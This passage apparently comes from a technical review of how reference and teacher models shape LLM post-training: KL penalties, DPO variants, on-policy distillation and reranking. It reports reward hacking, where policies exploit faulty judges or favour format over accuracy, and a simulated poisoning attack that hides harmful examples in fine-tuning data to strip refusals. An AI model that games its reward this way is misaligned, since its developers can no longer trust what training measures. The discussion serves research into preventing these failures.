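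The argument for it is that a flat region in the model's parameters corresponds to responses whose reward changes little when the response changes slightly. True quality should also change gradually between similar responses, so a sharp jump in reward between them is probably an error in the reward, such as when a judge gives a wrong answer a top score once it contains a particular tag. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have, so the support for language models is mainly experimental.

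The training program corrects each update by computing the gradient, shifting the parameters slightly along it, computing the gradient again on the same responses, and using the difference between the two gradients. In a mathematics run on eight GPUs, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table. This weakens the case for a fixed reference even when the reward is unreliable, because a developer might prevent much of the reward hacking without penalizing every behavior the reference lacks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could settle on a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong, though they did not observe this.

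Even a reward computed by a program is not fully reliable. In the GSM8K runs, a response could earn up to 3 points for following the format and up to 2 for a correct answer. Without regularization, the 0.5B model favored the format over accuracy. Gradient regularization made it follow the format slightly less well but solve more problems.

The team also trained the 1.5B model on MATH, a harder benchmark, without a KL penalty. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, it fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2%.

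Better rewards can also reduce the need for a reference model. On GSM8K, gradient regularization with the 1.5B judge reached the same accuracy as unregularized training with a stronger 4B judge, in about the same time (84 and 88 minutes). A developer who wants to drop an outdated reference could therefore improve the judge instead.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides, describes the choices of several developers, and Ackermann and colleagues add a few more:

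| Recipe | KL penalty in RL | Reason or detail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | kept | included in its GRPO objective |
| Kimi K2 | kept | training stability |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, Skywork OR-1 | β = 0 | verifiable rewards |
| DAPO | removed | exploration in long reasoning |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | removed | freedom to move further from the base model |
| GLM-5 | removed | faster improvement |
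| Kimi K3 | not mentioned in its RL objective | Lambert treats this as a quiet omission |

Trust in the reward is the most common explanation, and Lambert endorses it. The GSM8K results support it when a program checks the answers but not when a language model judges them, and a task with "verifiable" rewards may use either method.

Another argument, which Dymetman reports, is that the penalty is too conservative to allow enough exploration in long chains of reasoning. This fits the earlier calculation that small differences per token add up to a large penalty over a long response.

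A training recipe may omit the penalty for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result, so its absence is not always evidence that the penalty did harm. The penalty requires a second model in memory, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference together did not fit on two H100 GPUs.

Published formulas can also be misleading. In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to alternate between reasoning and running code. Their objective includes a KL term, but their list of settings gives its coefficient as 0.0. RL raised their Qwen2.5-7B model's score on MATH500 from 70.4 to 84.7 but lowered its score on AMC23, another mathematics benchmark, from 68.1 to 64.0. These results show that a tool-using agent can learn without a KL penalty, but because they didn't repeat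 the run with one, we can't tell how it would have changed the scores.

Using the SFT snapshot as the reference might have done only modest harm, because He and colleagues had already used SFT to teach the model the exact format for calling the code interpreter.

Developers who kept the penalty mostly did so for stability. NVIDIA's long run, described earlier, used a very small β and periodically replaced the reference. But stability does not necessarily require an old reference, because a developer can instead penalize large departures from a recent policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained policies from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt, and GRPO's error rate rose during training when its KL term was removed. That term, with β = 0.04, compared the policy with the version that had generated the current samples.

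### Effects on general skills

Lambert is optimistic about training without a penalty. While developing Tülu 3, an open model, his team found that RL with verifiable rewards changed behaviour selectively. For example, the model learned mathematics without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

Models that process images have done worse. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for reasoning alone, and its performance on perception fell by 7%. In another comparison, a model trained only on mathematics fell behind the base model after 100 iterations. These results show that narrow rewards can damage other skills, but not whether a KL penalty would have prevented it.

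In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, the model scored 57.8 before RL, 60.5 after RL with a KL penalty and 64.1 after RL without one, so it improved less than half as much with the penalty as without it. On general image benchmarks, the model trained with the penalty did better.

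Without the penalty, the MathVista score rose quickly and later declined, which Hong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. With the penalty, it rose slowly and was still rising. A short run could therefore make the penalty look worse than a long one would, although NVIDIA found that the penalty became an obstacle later in training.

*APO* proposes a penalty that depends on how difficult a problem is for the current policy. For each problem, the policy writes eight responses, and d is the share that are wrong. The penalty coefficient for a correct response is then

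β · (1 − e^(e·(d − 1)))

where e is about 2.718. If only one of the eight responses is correct, that response gets 29% of the usual penalty. If seven are correct, each of them gets 91%. Wrong responses always get the full penalty.

With this change, the MathVista score rose to 66.1, higher than with no penalty. When the penalty instead fell in a straight line as d rose, the score reached only 63.5, slightly below the run with no penalty. Gaps of one or two points between single scores are weak evidence that one penalty curve is better than another.

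The final version of the method also discourages long wrong answers. With both changes, the model improved on two general benchmarks, from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU. The training data included some general image tasks, which may account for part of the improvement.

Unlike certainty weighting, the *APO* method can help when the reference is confidently wrong. Suppose a checker accepts "Brandt" as the new mayor and the policy gives that name in one response out of eight. The method greatly reduces the penalty on that response, no matter how much probability the reference assigns to "Abbott". But as the policy learns the new name, d falls and the penalty returns to almost full strength. The penalty stops only when all eight responses are correct, because the method then leaves the problem out of the update. If the policy never gives the new name, the method has no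 correct response to apply the smaller penalty to.

How well a standard penalty preserves old skills also varies with the model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* included a 0.6-billion-parameter model in its experiment that trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. Under reverse KL, this model kept far more of its mathematics than the two larger ones, scoring 68 on the scale used earlier, but it learned less chat than without a penalty (85 against 100). Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the losses of the 4-billion-parameter model show that a penalty can slow learning and still fail to preserve old skills.

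## The reference model inside preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes the reference model in its loss instead of adding a separate KL penalty. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs in which a labeler has marked one response as preferred and the other as rejected. The reference model affects how much the policy learns from each pair, so an outdated reference can reduce learning from the pairs that would correct the reference's errors.

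### How the reference enters the loss

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, give a short derivation. It takes the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective and solves for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

DPO also assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ is σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When we substitute the first formula into the second, Z cancels. What remains depends on two margins, one for the policy and one for the reference:

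M_π = ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x)

M_ref = ln π_ref(y⁺|x) − ln π_ref(y⁻|x)

A positive margin means that the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The DPO loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β · (M_π − M_ref))

This loss falls whenever the policy's margin rises above the reference's, even if both are negative. Each update raises the policy's margin with a strength proportional to the weight

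w = σ(−β · (M_π − M_ref))

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so w is initially 0.5 for every pair. w then shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference's.

### Learning slows too early

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, describe a failure they call premature satisfaction. Suppose β is 1, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's margin is −1. The reference gives the rejected response 20 times the probability of the preferred one. The policy has reduced that ratio to 2.7 but still favors the rejected response. The weight has already dropped to σ(−2) = 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. A loss that ignored the reference would have a weight of σ(1) = 0.731.

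The same thing can happen with new facts and refusals. In the first mayor example, the reference gives "Brandt" a probability of 0.01 and "Abbott" 0.99, so a pair that prefers "Brandt" has a reference margin of −4.6. For the refusal, if the reference gives the harmful answer a thousand times the probability of the refusal, the margin is −6.9. The table shows the weight once the policy gives the two responses equal probability. Without a reference, the weight would be 0.5 in every case.

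| Pair | Reference margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mayor | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Two long responses | −100 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

A β of 1 is high for DPO. The open chat models Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with a β of 0.1, and at 0.1 the reference barely slows learning of a one-word answer. Long responses are a bigger problem because small differences per token add up, as they do in the KL penalty. Over 500 tokens, a difference of 0.2 nats per token is enough to produce a margin of −100.

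Even a reference that almost always complies with harmful requests may give a one-line refusal a higher probability than a specific 300-token harmful answer, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. The reference margin is then positive, and premature satisfaction doesn't arise. Premature satisfaction is more likely when the preferred refusal is long and explains its reasons. It could also affect pairs for tool use. *The Reasoning Trap*, a 2025 paper on tool hallucination, uses invented tool calls and needless refusals as rejected responses, and a reference with no tool training may well favour some of these over the preferred responses.

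Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how far training must go to correct the reference's ranking of a pair. For the policy to give the preferred response the higher probability, the loss on that pair must fall to −ln σ(−β · M_ref). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, and Yuan and colleagues' example must reach 0.049. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. By the point of lowest validation loss, after which it began to overfit, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Training had mostly widened margins that were already positive.

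The reference would matter far less if training reached the optimum. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr's DPO model ranked 42% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by total probability. They calculated that the exact optimum would rank between 90% and 100% correctly, depending on β. In this case the reference probably does harm mainly by slowing learning, since the objective itself allows most of the corrections.

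### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues found that a stronger reference model reduces disagreement with the labels only to a degree. They calculated margins on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT model and a preference-trained model. Even the preference-trained model ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in about 45% of pairs.

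Not all of that 45% reflects outdated knowledge or poor judgment. The team summed log-probabilities without adjusting for length, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. The third model had also been trained with SimPO, which compares average log-probability per token, so its training did not directly optimize the order of the totals.

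The remedy of Yuan and colleagues, called HyPO, changes one line of the DPO code. It replaces M_ref with max(0, M_ref), so the loss is

−ln σ(β · (M_π − max(0, M_ref)))

The loss treats the reference as neutral when it disagrees with the label and is unchanged when it agrees. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.731. In the new mayor example, the weight at even odds becomes 0.5 for any β.

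To isolate this change, the team trained the same Llama-3-8B SFT model with each method for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using β = 0.01 and the SFT model as the reference. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
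|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

In a direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Training took about as long (7.1 and 7.2 hours).

The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and a fixed extra margin that the policy must exceed. On the Llama-3 models, this full version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval. Without the two additions, the one-line change beat DPO by 4.7 points, roughly half of the full gain.

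Lowering β also weakens the reference, but does so on every pair. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tried this with a Mistral-7B SFT model in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 14.0 to 16.3. At 0.005 the model ranked more pairs correctly (70%, up from 61%), but its score fell to 12.4. Tulu 2 produced degenerate text at that setting. HyPO's gain at β = 0.01 therefore probably isn't due only to an overly strong constraint, although Yuan and colleagues did not test lower values.

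HyPO may lose some of the reference's protection. On GSM8K, the models trained with it scored below their starting points in all four main settings and below DPO in three. Llama-3-Instruct dropped the most, from 74.8 to 70.3. HyPO still beat DPO in three of the four settings when scores were averaged over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. These experiments used general instruction data, so they don't show how well HyPO teaches facts or refusals that the reference lacks.

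### Removing the reference altogether

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference from the loss. Their method compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires the preferred one to lead by a fixed margin γ:

−ln σ((β/|y⁺|) · ln π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · ln π(y⁻|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. β no longer controls the penalty for moving away from a reference, and its typical values are much higher, between 2 and 2.5. Premature satisfaction cannot occur because the loss contains no reference.

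In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and memory per GPU by about 10%, although a more careful implementation of DPO could match the memory saving.

These gains depend more on dividing by length than on removing the reference. Without the division, SimPO's win rate on the Mistral base setting fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. Liu, Liu and Cohan isolated the effect of the reference by deleting it from DPO and otherwise changing only β, which they retuned. The model ranked more pairs correctly (70%, up from 61%), but its AlpacaEval score fell from 16.3 to 12.8 and its responses doubled in length. A long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference, so dividing one probability by the other largely cancels the effect of length.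 Even an outdated reference can provide this correction, and a loss without a reference needs another way to correct for length.

In later comparisons, SimPO's advantage over DPO also seems to depend on the starting model. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tuned both methods on newer models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, SimPO won by 34.7% to 24.8%, but with the Instruct version DPO was slightly ahead, by 52.2% to 51.7%. The pattern was the same with the Llama-3.2-3B models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two responses in each pair were closer in length in the Instruct experiments, so length normalization had less to correct.

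Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, and their models stayed fairly close to the starting model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They also warn that a model trained without a reference could in principle reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text.

This stability does not carry over reliably to training in which the policy writes its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that SimPO, apart from its length normalization and fixed margin, corresponds to RL with a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty. They ran that kind of RL on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of three sizes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with a KL penalty, all three over-optimized the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a twentieth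 of that rate and never beat its SFT starting point. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between sizes may be noise.

DPO holds the policy to the reference model less tightly than its derivation suggests. The KL penalty in RL applies to any response the policy generates, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the stored responses. Nguyen and colleagues show that the resulting pull toward the reference approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to it. Once the policy has moved further away, training can shift probability toward responses that no labeler has compared.

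*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) illustrates this with three possible responses and one pair, in which a labeler preferred a to b. DPO can minimize its loss by cutting the probability of b to zero, whatever probability a has. The remaining probability can go to c, even if c is the worst of the three. In the mayor example, DPO might thus stop the model from answering "Abbott" without making "Brandt" its usual answer. HyPO doesn't prevent this, because it also uses only the margin. Liu, Lu and colleagues add an SFT loss on the preferred response, which directly raises the probability of "Brandt".

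### When the label is wrong

So far the label has been right and the reference wrong. Suppose instead that a labeler marks "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and rejects "Canberra", to which the reference gives a probability of 95%. The reference margin is −2.9, almost the same as in the example of Yuan and colleagues. At β = 1, DPO's weight falls to 0.05 by the time the policy reaches even odds, which limits the damage. HyPO keeps the weight at 0.5, so it reinforces the error more strongly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when the reference is right and the label is wrong. SimPO has the same weakness, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that its fixed margin continues to push the policy toward the preferred response after that response is ahead, whether or not it is factual.

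DPO also has limited resistance to wrong labels. Every pair, mislabelled or not, starts with a weight of 0.5, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO tends to overfit mislabelled pairs.

Pan and colleagues take the opposite approach to HyPO and learn less from pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. They first train a model with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the original model and train it on the same pairs, with the first result as the reference. Pairs that the first run learned well get more weight. This raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points. Extra training alone does not explain the gain, since with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the method reached 39.3%, while two epochs of ordinary DPO reached 35.2%.

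The two approaches are compatible if the meaning of a disagreement with the label depends on the reference. A model trained before the election prefers "Abbott" because it is out of date, so its disagreement is no evidence against the label. If a model has trained on the preference pairs and still prefers "Canberra", the label is more suspect, because the rest of the data did not support it. TR-DPO updates the reference during training, which also lets the reference learn from the pairs. Even then, persistent disagreement can mean that a correct pair is hard to learn, so a developer would still need to check the answer.

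## Distilling from an older teacher

Unlike DPO, on-policy distillation has no labels that can contradict the reference model. It usually has no reward either, so the reference model, called the teacher, supplies the whole training signal. Developers often choose an older model as the teacher because it still has a skill that the newer one has lost. Training on the older model can also erase what the newer one has learned, depending largely on the prompts.

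### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by an AI company, sets out the procedure. The policy in training, called the student, writes a response to each prompt. The training program then runs the teacher over the same tokens, without letting it write anything, and gives each token the score

ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token)

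An RL update raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative scores. Training therefore lowers the student's probability for a token it has written whenever that probability is higher than the teacher's. In RL code that already has a KL penalty, swapping the reference model for the teacher can take one line. The method descends from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2010 in which an expert corrects the learner in situations the learner has reached.

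Suppose the teacher and student are the reference and policy from the first mayor example. The teacher gives "Brandt" a probability of 0.01 and "Abbott" 0.99, while the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The token scores −4.5 when the student correctly answers "Brandt" and +2.3 when it gives the obsolete answer, "Abbott".

These are the same log-ratios as in the KL penalty, but distillation has no reward to offset them. In RL with β at 0.02, a reward gap of about 0.14 between the two names would cancel the pull toward "Abbott". In distillation, the only optimum is the teacher's distribution, in which "Brandt" has a probability of 1%. The Lab calls its training signal "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher, but with an outdated teacher that behaviour includes naming the wrong mayor.

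The penalty falls mainly on the token where the new information enters. In one of the Lab's examples, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher assigns low probability to the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text. In the same way, once the student has written "Brandt", an outdated teacher will barely penalize a second mention of the name. The Lab also scores each token separately, so an unfamiliar style elsewhere in the response does not add to the penalty on the name.

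A firmly learned fact is harder to dislodge. When the student gives "Brandt" 90%, the average update lowers that name's log-odds with a strength of 0.61. At 99.9%, the strength is only 0.01, because training relies on the contrast between responses and this student almost never writes "Abbott". Forward KL removes this protection. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) explains that the push on each token is then proportional to the plain difference between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.99 for the near-certain student.

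### The company-documents experiment

Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on the documents. The model's knowledge of them improved, but it became much worse at following instructions. Mixing in chat responses written by the original Qwen3-8B reduced the damage, but no mixture eliminated it. Updating only a small set of added parameters did not prevent the damage either, and the model learned less from the documents.

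The Lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and distilled on prompts from Tulu 3, a broad set of chat and instruction-following requests. It used questions about the documents to test knowledge and the IF-eval benchmark to test instruction-following.

| Model | Document questions | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
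| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student's knowledge score rose by five points during distillation, even though the teacher had never seen the documents and could only guess at the answers. The Lab attributes the rise to transfer from chat skills. The Lab had also found that training on raw documents makes a model worse at answering questions, so distillation probably restored the student's ability to answer questions using what it had already learned.

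The new knowledge survived because the prompts were not about it. Distillation compares the two models only on text that the student writes, and a student asked for a packing list or a limerick seldom mentions an internal project. On such prompts the models differ mostly in how well they follow instructions, which the older model did better.

A more demanding test would distil from the same teacher on questions about the documents. If the argument above is right, the knowledge score should fall from 36% toward the teacher's 18%, and fall faster when more of the prompts are document questions. The test should also track individual answers, because a five-point average gain can hide facts the student lost.

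Even training on unrelated prompts can damage the new skill, since every update changes parameters that the skill may also use. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on role-play, which cut its average on nine general benchmarks from 53.4 to 30.9. They then distilled from the original model on general prompts and from the role-play model on role-play prompts. The updates from the two teachers mostly pointed in opposing directions, so they partly cancelled out.

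The role-play score nevertheless held up, at 41.1 before distillation and 42.9 after, presumably because the role-play teacher kept reinforcing the skill. Chen, Ou and colleagues got better results by alternating the teachers, with three updates from the original model for every one from the role-play model. When they used five instead of three, the role-play score started to decline.

Old skills may also recover less fully than in the Lab's experiment. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions, tool use or medicine, then applied the Lab's recipe. Distilling from the original model restored only part of what the student had lost on six general benchmarks.

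### When the prompts cover the new knowledge

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran a version of the demanding test using a skill instead of facts. Their student was JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after further RL training in mathematics. They distilled it on mathematics prompts, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher. Accuracy fell almost exactly to its level before RL.

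A stronger teacher did not help. Li and colleagues repeated the run with R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family that scores slightly higher than the student on the same benchmarks. The student's scores fell to the same level as with the first teacher, along a nearly identical path. The researchers conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, which both teachers share, and that a teacher's benchmark score does not predict the result. An older teacher can therefore make the student worse even if it is the better model overall.

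A student also moves readily toward its teacher when the roles are reversed. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, distillation closed more than 80% of the gap between them. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab distilled an RL-trained model back into its base model, which matched the RL-trained model's mathematics score in under 10 updates, whereas RL had needed 70. An outdated teacher could presumably undo RL just as quickly if the distillation prompts overlapped with those used in RL.

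The closest evidence about facts comes from researchers who wanted the student to forget them. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had removed hazardous biology from the model's pretraining data. The student, Zephyr-7B, had this knowledge. The team distilled on a corpus of hazardous biology, so the training text covered what the teacher lacked.

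Afterwards the student scored 31.3% on a fill-in test of the removed knowledge, not far above the teacher's 24.6%. Fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics raised the student's score by only 0.7 points, whereas a student that had unlearned the same material by a standard method regained 8.2 points. This is a problem for a developer who accidentally distils from an outdated teacher, because further training on other subjects may not restore the missing facts.

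The student also seems to have picked up weaknesses outside biology. It solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32.5% for the student that used the standard unlearning method and 10.6% for the teacher. The Deep Ignorance model is not an earlier copy of Zephyr, and an earlier copy might harm unrelated abilities less because it would resemble the student more closely. But a teacher that lacks certain facts would still suppress them in the same way.

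### Giving the teacher the new information

An old model can teach a new fact if the fact is in its prompt. Given an article about the election, even a teacher trained before the vote would assign "Brandt" a high probability. Shenfeld and colleagues built a training method on this idea. The teacher and student are versions of the same model. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains an example of a good answer and, for new facts, the source article. To match the teacher, the student must store the information in its weights.

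They tested the method on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without naming the event.

| Training | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
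|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Distillation from the informed teacher | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

When the teacher's prompt included the article but no worked answer, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%.

The team compared three teachers: a frozen copy of the original model, the current student, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student, whose weights move a small fraction of the way toward the student's after each update. Training with the frozen teacher was stable but consistently reached lower performance, because the teacher did not benefit from what the student had learned. When the student was its own teacher, small random changes fed back into the training signal and grew until training diverged. Training with the EMA teacher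 was stable and gave the best results.

This comparison isolates a disadvantage of old weights that remains even when the prompt supplies the missing information. A teacher given the right answer can still use it less effectively than a more recent model would. An EMA does not remove every problem with moving teachers, and some of these problems appear only in long runs.

A moving average of the student can also preserve its old skills while it learns new ones from other models. *Slow-Fast Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Capability Preservation* (2026) keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student as a record of its general abilities. The method removes only the component of each teacher's update that pushes the student away from this slower copy. It had the best average on specialist tasks among the distillation methods compared, using vision-language models of three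 sizes.

Putting the answer in the teacher's prompt can damage self-correction. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues used a copy of the initial student as the teacher and added the full solution of each mathematics problem to its prompt. All five reasoning models they trained this way became less accurate when allowed to think at length. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over three competitions fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

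The teacher's old weights were not the main cause. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher and no solution in its prompt, the same student improved to 39.2%. Adding the solution to that prompt brought the student down to 35.0%. A model that has the solution has little need for "wait" or "maybe", so it gives those tokens a low probability and training discourages them. In the restaurant-bill example, a teacher with the correct total in its prompt might penalize the hesitation that leads the student to notice the double-counted tip.

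Giving only the final answer did less harm than giving the full solution. The risk is probably small for short factual questions, which need little deliberation.

### Refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Developers can then use the model from before fine-tuning, which still refuses correctly, to restore the refusals. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who trains Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and hides 1,500 harmful examples in the training data. The resulting model wrote good queries but also answered 62.7% of harmful requests.

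To repair the attacked model, the team used the original model as the teacher on harmful prompts and the attacked model as the teacher on database prompts. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm computes its loss on stored training examples, and the student never generates its own responses. The table shows results with a minimal prompt format, plus the harmful-answer rate with the model's usual chat format.

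| Model | Correct queries | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| Attacked | 60.3% | 62.7% | 26.6% |
| Repaired with both teachers | 60.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Repaired with the original model only | 56.3% | 23.0% | 1.9% |

The last row shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The original model got no queries right, yet a student that learned only from it kept most of its new skill because the training prompts were all harmful requests. The student still lost four points, which suggests some interference. The repaired models also inherited the original's weakness of refusing much less reliably in the minimal format than in the chat format.

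A student could lose its refusals much as JustRL-1.5B lost its gains in mathematics. If a developer distils from a snapshot taken before safety training and the prompts include harmful requests, the teacher will favour compliance, and the student should learn to comply too.

Refusals that survive distillation may still be fragile. Shang and colleagues examined this by distilling SafeLM-1.7B, whose pretraining data included many refusals, into SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining. They then fine-tuned the students on harmless mathematics problems. All the models in the table also had standard safety training, and general ability is the average score on four benchmarks.

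| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, SafeLM teacher, teacher-written text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, SafeLM teacher, student-written text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

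All the students looked safe before fine-tuning, but only the one distilled from SafeLM on the student's own responses stayed reasonably safe afterwards. A safety check right after distillation would therefore have missed the difference. On-policy training probably helped because SafeLM could correct the unsafe continuations that the student was likely to write.

Some of SafeLM's robustness did not transfer to the distilled student. When the team replaced 20% or more of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the student was no safer than one trained without distillation, while SafeLM remained much safer.

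The student did not inherit SafeLM's poor general ability. The safety-related prompts may explain part of this, but the team also gave 30% of the training weight to ordinary instruction data, which would have protected the student's other skills.

In a more extreme example, *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model steered toward refusal. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the student learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming overcautious on harmless ones. A teacher can evidently respond wrongly to most user requests and still pass on the one behaviour a developer wants.

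A frozen copy of the student can also teach refusals that it would not reliably give unprompted. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) adds safety guidance to the copy's prompt and trains the student, without that guidance, to match it. This preserved more of the student's reasoning ability than distillation from an external teacher. Most of the change was in the early tokens where a response turns toward compliance or refusal. An outdated teacher that favours compliance would probably damage the student at the same few tokens, so a developer who checks only the average divergence over whole responses could easily miss it.

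## Reranking, filtering and grading with an older model

Even when an older model isn't part of the training loss, it can hold back a newer one. Developers also use older models to choose among finished answers, remove bad examples from training data, and grade responses. A KL penalty makes an unfamiliar answer less likely, but these uses can discard it completely.

### Choosing among several samples

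In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This exploits errors in a reward model much as RL does. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with 25% wrong preference labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Choosing among more than 16 responses made the results worse. The paper describes a remedy that adds a penalty for straying from a reference model. With a KL penalty, each finished response gets the score

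r(x,y) + λ · ln π_old(y|x)

where π_old is the older model and λ sets how much its opinion counts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) justifies this kind of compromise on the grounds that both the reward model and the reference are imperfect.

Suppose the older model gives the new mayor's name a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the old mayor's name 0.9. The new name's log-probability is then lower by ln(0.9/10⁻⁴), or 9.1 nats, which at λ = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.91 reward points. The new name still wins if a checker gives 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one, but it loses if a learned reward model scores it only 0.5 higher than the old name.

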